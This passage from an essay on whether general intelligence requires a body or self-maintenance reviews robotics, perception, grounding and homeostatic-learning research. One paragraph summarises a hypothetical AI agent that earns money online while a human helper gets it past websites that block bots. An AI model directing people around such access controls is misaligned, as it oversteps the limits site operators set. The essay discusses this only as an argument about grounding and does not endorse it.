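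A supporter of the scaling view can easily accept that a body helps. If a body is needed to acquire intelligence, the sufficiency claim is false for models trained only on text but could still be true for models trained through robots. If a body is part of intelligence, the description claim is at best incomplete, no matter how well scaled-up systems perform.

Brooks's robots show that a machine can get around an office with very little internal description of it. This is evidence that a body helps, because the robot can sense the room instead of storing its details, but it doesn't show that the same approach could produce a machine that can do a mathematician's work.

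### The kittens in the carousel

In 1963, Richard Held and Alan Hein tested whether an animal has to move itself to learn to see properly. They raised kittens in the dark and put them in pairs in a lighted carousel for three hours a day. One kitten could walk, and its movements pulled the other around through a mechanical link. Both kittens saw much the same things, but only the walking kitten controlled what it saw.

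Held and Hein then placed each kitten on a visual cliff, a platform with a shallow edge on one side and an apparent drop on the other. The active kittens told the two sides apart, but the passive kittens showed no sign of doing so.

The passive kittens might have failed simply because they had become listless or afraid to move. In 1970, Hein, Held and a colleague tested this by giving both kinds of experience to the same kitten. One eye was open while the kitten walked, and the other while a machine carried it. The kitten passed the cliff test when using the first eye but failed with the second, so general fear or listlessness can't explain the result. Other kittens were carried passively before they were allowed to walk. They learned to stretch out their legs toward an approaching surface, but took longer than kittens that had always walked.

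Held's team found something similar in people who wore prisms that shifted everything they saw to one side. People who walked around in the prisms gradually corrected for the shift, while people who moved by wheelchair did not, whether an experimenter pushed them or they controlled the wheelchair themselves. To correct for the shift in the time they had, people apparently needed to walk, the activity that the prisms had disrupted, and not just control their own movements.

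Other researchers had trouble repeating these results, which seem to show that a body is needed to acquire certain abilities. Several found that passive participants adapted to prisms as well as active ones, and some found adaptation with no movement at all. In 1988, Richard Walk and colleagues suggested that the passive kittens had failed because they had nothing to pay attention to. They gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch and let others drive a small cart by lifting their heads to press a switch. Both groups learned to see depth without walking, while kittens that had the same amount of light but less reason to pay attention did not.

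By the late 1970s, most researchers studying prism adaptation had concluded that moving oneself helps but isn't essential. The psychologist Irving Rock explained that movement matters because it lets certain information register. That is also the best reading of the kitten experiment. The experiment supports the claim that a body helps, but only weakly supports the claim that a body is needed. Because all the kittens had bodies, it could not show what a learner without one would lack.

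The kitten experiment does count against a crude version of the growth claim, in which only the amount of data matters. Both kittens received similar images, but the active one learned more from them. A defender of the computational view can reply that the active kitten had extra data, because its brain also received a record of its own movements and could compare each movement with the change in view that followed. Acting can settle questions that watching alone can't, as in Thomas's barometer example.

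### Bodies that replace computation

A body can also reduce the amount of computation a task needs. The clearest examples are passive-dynamic walkers, legged machines that walk down a gentle slope without motors or controllers. Each leg swings forward like a pendulum, with a stop that keeps the knee from bending the wrong way. When the foot lands, the other leg begins to swing. The machine loses energy each time a foot hits the ground, and gravity replaces it.

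Collins, Ruina and colleagues (2005), in *Efficient bipedal robots based on passive-dynamic walkers*, adapted these machines to walk on level ground. Teams at Cornell, Delft and MIT each built a robot with a small source of power in place of the slope. In the Cornell robot, the power comes from the ankles:

1. The left leg swings forward, with every motor off.
2. A switch under the left foot detects that it is about to land.
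3. A spring extends the right ankle, pushing the robot forward.
4. A small motor winds the spring back up while the right knee unlocks.
5. The right leg swings forward, and the cycle repeats with the sides reversed.

The whole program takes 68 lines of code. The processor receives about 20 bits at each step, and only seven of those concern the ground. A conventional robot continuously measures and corrects all its joint angles. If it had five joints, read each one 200 times a second with 12 bits of precision, and took one step a second, it would process 12,000 bits per step, about 600 times as many as this robot.

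The Cornell robot needs so little information because the shape of its body controls the rest of its motion. Its thighs and shins have nearly human proportions, which make its legs swing at the right speed. Each arm is fixed to the opposite leg, which reduces twisting. The Delft robot keeps its balance sideways with ankles that work like the steering mechanism on a skateboard. When the robot starts to lean, the ankles turn it in the direction of the lean, which keeps the robot from falling over without a sensor to detect the lean or a program to respond to it.

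Collins and colleagues compared efficiency by dividing the energy a walker uses by both its weight and the distance it covers. The Cornell robot weighs about 124 newtons (12.7 kilograms) and uses 11 watts at 0.4 meters a second. That is 27.5 joules per meter, and dividing by 124 gives about 0.2. They also calculated a figure that counts only the mechanical work of the motors or muscles.

| Walker | Total energy | Mechanical work only |
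|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.2 | 0.05 |
| Cornell robot | 0.2 | 0.055 |
| Delft robot | 5.3 | 0.08 |
| MIT robot | 10.5 | about 0.02 (estimate) |
| Honda's Asimo | 3.2 (estimate) | 1.6 (estimate) |

All three robots needed far less mechanical work than Asimo, a humanoid robot that controlled its joint angles precisely. But only the Cornell robot was efficient overall. The Delft robot lost most of its energy reducing the pressure of its gas supply, and the MIT robot had a powerful computer on a light body that walked slowly.

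The comparison with Asimo is also somewhat unfair, because the Cornell robot could only walk forward, while conventional humanoid robots could make a variety of movements. Even at its best, the Cornell robot walked successfully on only about 30% of attempts. It fell on uneven ground, and an average of one part broke per day of testing. A body that suits one task well can be nearly useless for others, as Deep Blue's chess hardware was.

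The Cornell team also deliberately gave up some energy efficiency. In theory, pushing off just before the other foot lands takes a quarter of the energy of pushing off just after. But the early push needed more precise timing and a stronger motor, so the team chose the later push to keep the controller simpler. Someone who judged the robot by energy use alone might mistake this choice for an error.

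The MIT robot shows that a good body can also reduce the need for data. It could already walk down a ramp with its ankles locked, so it only had to learn to keep walking on level ground. It did this by making small random changes to the 35 parameters of its controller and tracking which changes improved its walking. Learning usually took about ten minutes, or 600 steps, with no simulated practice. The robot then continued to adapt as it walked over bricks, tiles and carpet. Earlier learning robots had needed either an impractical number of simulated trials or ready-made movements.

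This is strong evidence that a body helps, but finding the right body took a search. The MIT team repeatedly improved the shape of the feet in simulation. The Cornell team tried feet of various shapes and stiffness, and only one version worked. Animals got their bodies through evolution, which is also a search. Much of the computation therefore took place before the robot's first step, just as a language model's training takes place before anyone uses it.

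The walkers could also be evidence that a body is part of intelligence. The controller and the legs produce the walking together, and the same 68 lines of code would be useless in a body of a different shape. This fits Bennett's argument that the success of software depends on the machine that runs it and the world it acts on. A defender of the computational view might answer that the swinging leg is itself computing where the foot should go, but then a falling stone is also computing its path to the ground, and the description claim would no longer be specific to intelligence. A better answer is that steady walking needs very little intelligence, so a body can take over the work of a controller without taking over any thinking. The walkers don't show that anything similar is possible for planning a trip or proving a theorem.

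### What language carries about the senses

Much of what a body learns is never written down. Neil Lawrence, a machine learning professor at Cambridge, compares people and machines by the ratio of their processing speed to their communication speed. If the brain performs 10^15 operations a second, a very uncertain figure, and speech carries 100 bits a second, a person's ratio is ten trillion. A computer that performs ten billion operations a second and sends a billion bits a second over a network has a ratio of ten. Computers can copy almost everything they hold to one another, but people can share only a tiny fraction of what they know and have to guess the rest.

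A model trained on text therefore learns from a thin summary of what its writers experienced. But the ratio doesn't measure how much of the missing part matters. Billions of people have written about the same world, so one writer may supply what another leaves out.

Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, compared language models' ratings of about 4,400 words with ratings that thousands of people had given under the same instructions. Of the 18 features rated, seven were not directly about sensing or moving, such as how pleasant or exciting a thing is. Six were about the senses, such as how much people experience a flower by smelling it. Five were about movement, such as how much people experience a flower through actions of the hand or foot.

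The table gives the number of features on which a model agreed with individual people about as well as people agreed with each other.

| Model | Non-sensory (of 7) | Sensory (of 6) | Movement (of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 7 | 4 | 2 |
| GPT-3.5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Gemini | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| PaLM | 2 | 0 | 0 |

Xu and colleagues found that a general difficulty with concrete words didn't explain the pattern. They also compared the models trained on both images and text, GPT-4 and Gemini, with the text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM. GPT-4 improved on GPT-3.5 most in the features most closely related to vision. How closely a feature was related to vision accounted for about 70% of the differences in improvement between those two models, and for 26% between Gemini and PaLM. GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in other ways, and OpenAI hasn't published the details. But the images probably helped, because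 a general improvement would not obviously favor visual features.

These models are several generations old, so the results are weak evidence about what current ones can do. The gap is also easier to close than it looks. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) gave GPT-4o-mini further training on people's ratings of about 2,400 words and tested it on 1,572 others. They measured whether the model's ratings put words near or far from each other in the same way as people's ratings. For people, pasta is more like noodles than like roses, even though pasta and roses both have a strong smell. The training raised the correlation between the model's pattern of similarities and the human one from 0.19 to 0.72.

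Training on Dutch ratings raised the correlation for English words to 0.58, so the model wasn't just memorizing words. The Dutch ratings covered only the senses, but the correlation for movement features in English also rose, from 0.11 to 0.35. Training on the material in a question-and-answer format helped much less. Wu and colleagues conclude that the form of the training task matters, as well as exposure to human judgments.

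This training involved no body, which counts against the idea that a model needs one to represent what things feel like to people. But the ratings came from people with bodies, and the model learned to predict their reports more accurately, which is different from recognizing a flower by its smell. Answering a direct question also differs from using the knowledge unprompted. When models produced words freely instead of giving ratings, no model's use of sensory and similar features correlated above 0.37 with people's, while the correlation among people was above 0.9. The models came closer to people when asked for ratings, and larger models came closer than smaller ones.

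People blind from birth provide a better test of what language can teach, because they are certainly intelligent and have never seen a color. Judy Kim, Marina Bedny and colleagues reported in 2021 that blind adults were less likely than sighted ones to say that bananas are yellow or stop signs red. But both groups reasoned about color in the same way. They expected two bananas, or two stop signs, to be more alike in color than two cars, and gave similar explanations. They also made similar judgments about invented objects, which they could not have heard about before.

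So language seems to convey how color works better than it conveys which color each thing has. This is good evidence that a person can understand what a particular sense detects without having that sense, but it doesn't show that a mind could do without senses altogether. Blind people can touch a banana, hear a car and move around in the world that other people describe to them, while a text-only model can do none of these things.

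### Robots trained like language models

The most direct test of scaling in the physical world is to train robots the way companies train language models. In the 1980s, the roboticist Hans Moravec observed that it is fairly easy to get computers to play chess and do mathematics, but very hard to get them to do things that people do without effort, such as picking up an object. If scaling can overcome that difficulty, bodies may be just one more source of data.

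In 2023, Google DeepMind introduced RT-2, an early vision-language-action model. The company took a network trained on images and text from the web and trained it further on recordings of people guiding a robot arm. The network receives a camera image and an instruction such as "pick up the apple," and produces a short string of numbers the way a language model produces words. Each number is between 0 and 255 and specifies part of a small movement, such as how far to move the arm to the left, turn the wrist or close the gripper. The arm makes the movement, the camera takes a new image, and the process repeats.

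In situations unlike those in the recordings, RT-2 succeeded 62% of the time, compared with 32% for a predecessor that was not trained on web data. Google DeepMind ran this test itself, and RT-2 was much larger than the predecessor. But the result suggests that knowledge acquired without a body can be useful to a robot. For example, a robot that has never handled a toy dinosaur can pick one out if its network was trained on text about dinosaurs and pictures of them.

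Researchers have also fitted scaling laws to robot data. Fanqi Lin and colleagues (2024) collected more than 40,000 demonstrations of tasks such as pouring water and tested the models trained on them in over 15,000 trials with real robots. Performance in new places with new objects improved roughly as a power law of the number of places and objects in the training data. Extra demonstrations in the same place with the same object soon stopped helping. Four people could collect enough varied data in an afternoon for a robot to succeed about 90% of the time at two tasks in unfamiliar places. This supports the growth claim for robots, provided that "more data" means more varied data. But each curve describes a single task, and the study doesn't show how many tasks a robot needs to practice before it can do one it has never been shown.

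Driving models have scaled more like language models. In 2025, researchers at Waymo, a self-driving car company, reported that a model for predicting traffic and planning a route through it improved predictably with compute, following a power law. As with language, the model needs far more data than a person does. It trained on 500,000 hours of driving, while a 16-year-old who has been awake for 16 hours a day since birth has had about 93,000 hours of experience of any kind, and can learn to drive in a few dozen more.

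Self-driving cars also show that machines can do demanding physical work well. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re reported in 2024 that over 25.3 million driverless miles, Waymo's cars led to 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers would have over the same distance. Insurance claims are better evidence than a company's own crash reports, although Waymo helped write the study. The cars drove only in areas Waymo had selected and mapped, so their record is a poor guide to how a machine would cope in a place nobody had prepared for it.

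Homes are harder because no two are alike and almost everything in them can move. In 2025, the company Physical Intelligence showed a robot tidying kitchens and bedrooms that were not in its training data. In the company's tests, a model trained in about 100 homes did nearly as well in a new home as one trained in that home. This is promising for scaling, but tidying a room slowly in a company's own test is much less than a household would expect from a person.

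The main obstacle is a lack of data. In *AGI Is Not Multimodal*, a 2025 essay in The Gradient, Benjamin Spiegel argues that scaling worked for text and images because huge amounts of both were already available. People had written the text and taken the photographs for other reasons, but nobody had recorded the forces in their fingers while they washed dishes. Companies that want such data have to pay for it, as researchers once had to pay to turn a chemistry textbook into logical statements.

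Spiegel also doubts that adding vision and action to a language model will produce real understanding. The board game Othello can be played entirely on paper because its moves determine the position, but a description of washing dishes leaves out most of what the hands have to deal with. A model trained to predict will also use a shortcut if the shortcut is easier to learn than the true rule. Even in Othello, researchers found that a model trained on moves had learned rules that don't always hold, such as that a square is empty if it was not played before a certain other square.

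This is a fair warning, but a shortcut that fails in a few cases can be replaced by a better rule if the training data include those cases. Robots also provide feedback that text doesn't, because a robot that makes a wrong prediction about a plate may break it. Spiegel's remedy is to use one system for all perception and another for all action, and let specialized methods for words or images emerge from learning. This partly agrees with Sutton, who also wanted researchers to build in less of their own structure.

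### Would success refute the embodied account?

If scaling made robots as capable around a house as people are, supporters of the scaling view would say that data and compute had solved the problem. Supporters of the embodied account would say they had been right, because the data came from bodies. Both could be correct, because one claim is about what solved the problem and the other is about where the data came from.

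Success would support the claim that a body helps, since recordings of physical work would have provided what text could not. It would partly undermine the claim that a body is needed for learning. A network that trains on recordings of other bodies is like the passive kitten, which saw the consequences of movements it didn't make. If the network worked well as soon as someone connected it to a robot, it would not have needed a body of its own to learn. A network that learned by trial and error on the robot would have used a body to learn, and companies can combine the two methods. No level of performance would settle the claim that a body is part of intelligence, because a supporter can always count the robot's body as part of the system that succeeded.

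The embodied account would be easier to test if its supporters made predictions about more than physical tasks. If general intelligence needs a body, a model trained partly on a robot's experience should eventually do better on some ordinary cognitive tasks than a model trained with the same compute but no such experience. It might be better at understanding stories about accidents, or at finding the cause of a machine's fault from a description. If it had no such advantage even with a great deal of robot data, that would suggest that a body helps with physical tasks but is not a source of general intelligence. A large advantage would mean that text alone is a poor route to AGI.

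### Grounding with and without a body

Ma and Narayanan argue that intelligence doesn't need a body by examining what each of the four abilities in their definition requires. Prediction requires no grounding, because language models predict text very well from statistics. Motivation does require grounding, because a system that only has symbols has no reason to prefer one to another. Understanding causes requires a system to act and see what changes. Learning from experience requires a way to tell good results from bad ones and get more of the good ones. A digital environment with consistent rules can supply all of this, as chess does for a program that learns by playing itself.

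The main example is a language model that tries to earn a certain amount of money on the internet. It keeps files as a memory, writes its own tools, sells software or data processing, and does more of whatever pays best. A cooperative human transfers the money and gets past websites that block bots, but only follows instructions and contributes no ideas.

The human's role is a weak point in the example. The agent has no body, so it relies on a human to do what it can't, and the human can use their understanding of the world to interpret the instructions if they are vague. This doesn't defeat the argument, since many office workers also rely on other people for physical tasks. But the agent's success would not show what software could achieve in a world without bodies.

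They also answer the objection that digital signals are too coarse to capture reality. Sampling a sound at more than twice its highest frequency is enough to reproduce it exactly, so about 40,000 samples a second can capture everything a person can hear. Human senses are also limited, and beyond a certain resolution people can't tell a picture from the real scene. A computer could therefore in principle receive as much detail as a person does, though this doesn't answer Spiegel's complaint that the right details haven't been recorded.

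Ma and Narayanan deny that intelligence requires a feel for the physical world, but they accept that having a body may be the only practical way to acquire one. A system might learn about gravity from video, but they call this extremely inefficient. They expect AI to become intelligent through bodies first, because it is so hard to simulate a rich and consistent environment. These concessions matter more to the sufficiency claim than the paper's conclusion does, because a company with limited money needs a route to AGI that is practical as well as possible.

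Fellous and colleagues disagree, and hypothesize that embodiment is necessary for general intelligence, though it may not be sufficient. Their report came out of a workshop of neuroscientists and engineers in August 2025. They point out that all the agreed examples of intelligent agents have bodies, and that a continuous line of evolution links the complex behavior of animals such as chimpanzees to that of people. Ma and Narayanan reject the first argument. All the agreed examples are also made of living cells, and few people would conclude from that alone that a machine can't be intelligent. The second argument is about how human intelligence arose, but other kinds could arise differently.

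Fellous and colleagues also argue that because a body takes time to sense and move, an animal that only reacted to what it had already sensed would always be late. It has to predict what will happen next, including the results of its own actions. They say this feedback may lead a system to develop models of itself and its surroundings, which it can use to try out plans before acting. They also expect pain and pleasure, or artificial versions of them, to guide learning. This is a plausible account of how bodies encourage planning, but it doesn't show that only bodies can, since a program that trades on a stock exchange also has to act on slightly outdated information.

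The two sides disagree less than they seem to, because they define "embodiment" differently. Ma and Narayanan use it to mean being present in physical space. For Fellous and colleagues, an embodied system can be "physical, biological, or simulated," as long as it senses and acts on its surroundings, has a body with physical constraints and keeps its identity over time. A simulated animal in a realistic virtual forest would therefore count as embodied for Fellous and colleagues but not for Ma and Narayanan, and if it became intelligent, it could be cited in support of both papers. The two positions conflict over the agent that earns money online, because it has feedback and a lasting memory but no body that obeys the laws of physics.

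Fellous and colleagues also accept that language models may already show "simulated" general intelligence, and suggest that moving from that to "actual" general intelligence may require a body. If the simulated kind differs by failing at tasks a typical person can do, further tests can detect the difference, and the dispute bears on the sufficiency claim. Otherwise the dispute is only about the description claim.

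## Intelligence as self-maintenance

A robot can have a body without maintaining it. People build the robot, charge it and replace its worn parts. Living things do this work themselves, and one version of the survival account holds that intelligence begins with this self-maintenance.

### The bacterium and the sugar

Maturana and Varela called this self-maintenance autopoiesis, from the Greek for "self-making". *Life and mind* (Thompson, 2004) gives three conditions for it. The system has a boundary, the boundary contains a network of chemical reactions, and the network keeps producing both itself and the boundary. A living cell meets all three, since its metabolism makes the membrane and the membrane holds in the chemicals that metabolism needs. A car factory does not qualify because it produces cars rather than itself.

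Thompson, a philosopher who had written a book with Varela, uses a bacterium to explain how self-maintenance could amount to a kind of cognition. The bacterium tumbles about until it happens to point in a direction where the sugar gets more concentrated, and then it swims forward. Receptors in its membrane detect the sugar, and rotating filaments push it along. What it senses depends on how it moves, and how it moves depends on what it senses. The argument then runs as follows:

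1. A system that keeps producing itself is an individual, distinct from its surroundings.
2. Things in those surroundings can help or harm it. Sugar is only a molecule until there is a bacterium that can use it, and then it is food.
3. The organism therefore gives things a value, approaching some and avoiding others. Varela called this sense-making.
4. Behaving in line with those values is cognition in its simplest form.

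Margaret Boden, a philosopher of cognitive science, objected that this confuses cognition with adaptation. Thompson replied that a living thing is adapted as long as it stays intact, and that cognition is the activity that keeps it intact.

If an organism is adapted until it falls apart, that reply doesn't explain why more sugar is better than less, or why a bacterium should respond to a shortage that hasn't yet harmed it. To explain this, Ezequiel Di Paolo, who studies artificial life, added a further condition in 2005 called adaptivity. An adaptive organism registers whether its conditions are improving or getting worse, and adjusts before it is too late. Thompson later accepted that life requires adaptivity too.

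Adaptivity brings the theory closer to the computational view than its supporters might like. A programmer could write the bacterium's rule in one line: keep swimming if there is more sugar than a moment ago, and otherwise tumble. Supporters can accept the rule and still say that it doesn't explain why more sugar is good for the bacterium when nothing is good or bad for the program.

### Having something to lose

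The philosopher Hans Jonas, whom Thompson quotes, wrote of the organism's "absolute interest" in its own continuation. An organism constantly replaces the material it is made of, and it dies if the exchange stops. This suggests that an outcome matters to a system only if it is better or worse for that system, which requires the system to have something to lose. An organism can lose its existence, whereas a chess program loses nothing when it is checkmated.

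Being able to cease to exist can't be enough to make things matter to a system. A candle flame depends on wax and air and can go out at any moment, yet nothing matters to it. Requiring adaptivity excludes the flame, because it does nothing to protect itself. It is harder to show that mortality is necessary. If a creature could feel pain but never die, its pain would surely matter to it. That suggests feeling is what counts, and bacteria may not feel anything. Thompson doesn't think sense-making has to be conscious, and *Could all life be sentient* (2025) distinguishes responding to a stimulus from being able to feel. So sugar matters to a bacterium only in the sense that it helps the bacterium stay alive.

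The argument still has to connect having something to lose with being intelligent. Christov-Moore, Juliani and colleagues (2025) try to do this in *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care*. They call an agent vulnerable if events can damage its ability to sense, act or decide, and mortal if it can enter a state from which it will never recover. In most reinforcement learning, a program that fails starts again, but a mortal agent gets no second attempt, so it benefits from keeping many options open. They argue that keeping options open requires a broad understanding of causes, including how the agent's own body works, because tricks that work on one task will fail when conditions change.

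They outline how to test this but report no experiment. The opposite result is also plausible. Rao's cautious people avoid danger by falling into routines, so they learn less. An agent that can be destroyed by one mistake may never try the actions it would learn the most from.

### Whose goals?

*What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (Bruiger, 2021) defines intelligence biologically as "the ability to survive." On this view, an inflexible reflex is no less intelligent than reasoning if it serves the organism. A tool has only derived intelligence, which belongs to its designer or user. Bruiger suspects that a fully autonomous AI would have to be an artificial organism, perhaps produced by some form of selection, and warns that it would have its own goals, which could conflict with ours.

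Bruiger compares intelligence with flight. Aerodynamics let engineers build machines that fly without flapping, but people supply the wish to get somewhere. The comparison can also support the other side, because an airplane really does fly even though it has no wish to travel. A program might likewise really be intelligent even though people supply its purposes.

Johannes Jaeger, a biologist and philosopher, goes further and denies that AI systems act at all. Jaeger (2023), in *Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry*, lists three differences between organisms and algorithms:

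- **Self-manufacture.** A cell makes its own parts, and its basic goal is to go on doing so. An algorithm's goals come from outside, even if the goal is as general as finding patterns in text.
- **Hardware and software.** Engineers keep a computer's programs separate from its machinery so that either can change without the other. An organism has no such division.
- **Large and small worlds.** An organism has to work out what its problems are from scarce and misleading information. An algorithm works only with data and instructions that someone has already made explicit.

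Jaeger's definition of general intelligence has seven parts. Algorithms can handle reasoning, problem solving and some kinds of learning, but Jaeger says they can't use common sense, set their own goals, deal with ambiguity or create new representations of knowledge. If anyone ever creates AGI, Jaeger expects it to come out of a biology laboratory.

The claim that machines lack goals of their own is weaker than it looks. Bacteria didn't choose to seek sugar either. Natural selection produced that tendency, much as training produces tendencies in a network. Jaeger answers that nobody told the organism to stay alive, but that doesn't make the goal its own. A better answer is that the goal belongs to the organism because pursuing it keeps the organism alive. This is consistent, but it means that a machine without self-maintenance has no goals of its own by definition, however it behaves.

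The other three limits are about performance, so evidence can count against them. Moshkovitz says that OpenAI's proof of the Unique Games Conjecture introduces a completely new construction, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that algorithms can't create new representations. Jaeger could reply that mathematics is a small world with explicit rules, and that ambiguous everyday problems are a fairer test. Jaeger also grants that algorithms may outdo people on particular cognitive tasks. A system could therefore meet the typical-person standard for AGI without being an agent in Jaeger's sense.

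### A network that feeds on digits

If need contributes to intelligence, giving a machine something like a need should improve it. Man, Damasio and Neven (2022), in *Need is All You Need*, tried this with a small neural network that classified images of handwritten digits. The digits also affected the network. Those from 5 to 9 could raise its learning rate, and those from 0 to 4 could lower it, much as coffee and beer affect a drinker. At regular intervals, such as every 100 images, the network decided whether to take in the digit in front of it:

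1. It guessed which digit the image showed.
2. It calculated the learning rate it would have after taking in that digit.
3. It simulated training itself on recent images, once at that rate and once at its current rate.
4. It took in the digit if the new rate gave more accurate results.

Man and colleagues made the task unstable by repeatedly choosing two digits and swapping their labels. After a swap, every image of a 0 might be labeled "nine". They compared the network with two others, one with a fixed learning rate of 0.005 and one whose rate drifted at random, and ran each version 20 times.

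With no swaps, the constant learning rate gave the best accuracy, but the network with a need was only slightly worse, and the gap stayed small up to about ten swaps per pass through the data. At 500 swaps per pass, or about one every 100 images, the constant-rate network did little better than guessing, while the network with a need kept improving. The pattern was similar with pictures of clothing. When calm and unstable periods alternated, the network with a need raised its learning rate during the instability but hardly lowered it afterwards.

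The advantage probably arose because a high learning rate lets a network overwrite outdated labels quickly, so any method that raised the rate at the right time should have helped. To isolate the effect of need, Man and colleagues would have had to test a network that tried slightly higher and lower rates at each interval without taking in any digits. Such a network might have done even better, since it wouldn't have had to wait for a digit that pushed the rate in the right direction. They acknowledge that they didn't compare their method with Adam, a standard training method that adjusts the size of its own steps.

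The network was also less vulnerable than the analogy suggests. In the published pseudocode, the learning rate changes in the direction the network predicted, even if it has misclassified the digit. A drinker who mistakes beer for coffee gets the effects of beer, but this network would get the effects of coffee. Its mistakes could still lead it to consider the wrong change, but the simulation would usually reject a harmful one.

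### Rewards from internal balance

Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, made bodily need the source of reward. "Homeostatic" refers to keeping internal conditions, such as temperature or blood sugar, close to a target. They define an animal's drive as its overall distance from its targets:

D = (Σ |h* − h|ⁿ)^(1/m)

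Here h is the current level of one internal quantity and h* is its target. The sum covers all the quantities. The constants n and m determine how quickly the drive grows as the animal gets further from its targets. An action's reward is the amount by which it lowers the drive.

Suppose n is 4, m is 2, and an animal is two units short of water and one unit short of food. Its drive is √(2⁴ + 1⁴), or about 4.12.

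| Action | Drive afterwards | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| Drink one unit of water | 1.41 | 2.71 |
| Eat one unit of food | 4.00 | 0.12 |

Drinking is worth far more because the shortage of water is greater. If the animal weren't thirsty, the same food would be worth 1.00. The theory explains why the value of food depends on the animal's condition, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning leaves that dependence to whoever sets the rewards.

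Keramati and Gutkin proved that the behavior that earns the most reward also keeps the animal closest to its targets over time, as long as later rewards count for less. Two routes that start with a drive of 3 show why this condition is needed. The safe route lowers the drive to 0 at once and keeps it there, while the dangerous one raises it to 6, holds it there for a step and then lowers it to 0. The rewards add up to 3 on both routes, so an animal that valued all rewards equally would have no reason to avoid the danger. If each step of delay takes 10% off a reward's value, the safe route is still worth 3 but the dangerous one is worth only 1.86.

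The theory also accounts for animals that act before a need arises. In earlier experiments, a distinctive signal came before each animal's daily injection of alcohol, which lowers body temperature. The drop in temperature gradually disappeared over eight days. On the ninth day the signal came without the alcohol, and the animals' temperature rose above normal, because their bodies had learned to warm up in advance. Simulated agents that earned rewards for staying near their target temperature learned the same response.

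This is a good model of how need can shape behavior, but the proof makes it harder to argue that need adds anything beyond reward. If maximizing a certain reward and keeping a body in balance lead to the same behavior, then a program that receives that reward will behave the same way with or without a body to keep in balance.

Later experiments point in the same direction. Dulberg, Dubey and colleagues gave simulated agents four needs, which they met by moving around a grid where different resources were plentiful in different places (*Modularity benefits reinforcement learning agents with competing homeostatic drives*, 2022). One agent had a single network that combined all four needs into one reward. The other had four smaller networks, one for each need, and chose the action with the highest total value across them. Both agents had about 1.09 million parameters.

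The agent with four networks did at least as well as the best single-network agents, with almost no random exploration. While one network steered the agent to meet its need, the others learned about places they wouldn't have steered it to. Halfway through, Dulberg and colleagues fixed one of the internal levels at 20, four times its target. The agent with four networks kept its other levels steady, while the single-network agent was badly disrupted and didn't clearly recover. Both agents had the same needs, so the difference came from how they learned.

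*Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior* (Yoshida and Man, 2025) comes closer to separating need from reward. In its simplest simulation, one agent has all the food and at each step either eats or passes food to a partner. A well-fed agent has a 10% chance of becoming hungry at each step. If either agent stays hungry for ten steps in a row, the run ends for both.

An agent rewarded only for meeting its own need rarely shared, whether or not it could observe its partner's hunger. It began to share when Yoshida and Man added half of its partner's drive to its own. Ending its partner's hunger had brought the agent no reward, but now brought about 1.47 before scaling, compared with about 2.94 for ending its own. The pairs then lasted much longer.

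The agent with the food depended on its partner from the start, because the partner's starvation would end the run for both. That dependence changed its behavior only when it was part of the reward. A supporter of the survival account can say that these agents had no real stake in continuing, and that writing a formula can't create one. This may be right, but then the experiments don't support the idea that real stakes produce intelligence. To test that idea, researchers would need to compare two agents with the same rewards and information, where only one suffers lasting damage to its senses or ability to learn when it fails.

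### Prediction in the service of persistence

Agüera y Arcas tries to combine the survival account of intelligence with the computational view. If life is itself computational, intelligence can be both computation and a way to keep going. Jamaica Gleaner's *Is AI really 'intelligent'?* (2026), a review of his book *What Is Intelligence?*, explains that he treats prediction as the basis of intelligence in every form of life. On this view, even a bacterium predicts events that affect its chances of survival, and brains are literally computers.

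The book also relies on the idea of function. Half a rock is still a rock, but cutting a kidney in half destroys what it does, so neither half is a kidney. On this view, intelligence belongs to systems that function, whether or not they are alive in the usual sense.

This gives Agüera y Arcas an answer to the complaint that AI has nothing at stake. Antikythera's *Evolutionary Transition*, a chapter of the book, describes AI as part of a larger living system. Major steps in evolution have often turned things that once reproduced separately into interdependent parts of a whole, as when single cells became animals. Similarly, most inhabitants of a modern city could not survive alone, just as one of their cells could not. People and machines now depend on each other, so an AI system can help the whole persist even if it does nothing to preserve itself.

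The answer works only if helping a larger system persist is enough for intelligence. A water pump also helps keep a city going, but it isn't intelligent. Agüera y Arcas can reply that the pump predicts nothing, but then prediction, rather than contribution to survival, distinguishes the AI system from the pump.

### Self-copying programs from random code

The main experiment behind this view tested whether something lifelike could arise from computation with no goal. In *Computational Life*, Agüera y Arcas, Alakuijala and colleagues (2024) filled a computer's memory with about 131,000 programs of 64 random bytes each. The programs ran in a version of Brainfuck, a deliberately minimal programming language. Only ten of the 256 possible byte values were instructions, which could move a position marker, add or subtract one, copy a byte or repeat a series of steps. The rest served only as data.

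The computer repeatedly picked two programs at random, joined them end to end, ran the result and separated them again. Because the instructions could overwrite any part of the joined program, each half could change the other. Nothing rewarded any particular behavior, but if a program happened to copy itself over its neighbor, there were then two copies, and each could do the same.

In 40% of 1,000 runs, self-copying programs took over within 16,000 rounds. The researchers detected this by compressing the memory, which shrinks a great deal when it is full of copies. They also ran several controls:

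| Version | Length | Runs with a takeover |
|---|---|---|
| Standard, with occasional random mutations | 16,000 rounds | 40% |
| No mutations, fixed pattern of pairings | 16,000 rounds | about 50% |
| Standard, stopped early | 128 rounds | 0.3% |
| One handwritten self-copier added | 128 rounds | 22% |

The early stop shows that self-copiers were rarely present at the start, because if they had been, they would often have taken over within 128 rounds. Takeovers were just as common without mutations, so Agüera y Arcas and colleagues concluded that self-copiers arose mostly from programs changing themselves and one another.

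Two years later, some of the same researchers revised this. In *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) built a detector that recognizes a self-copier directly, without waiting for it to take over. They then counted how many programs they had to test before finding one.

| Source of the programs | Average number tested |
|---|---|
| Pairs of programs changing each other | 5 million |
| Random bytes | 29 million |
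| Random bytes, about half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the byte 64 also made common | 94,000 |

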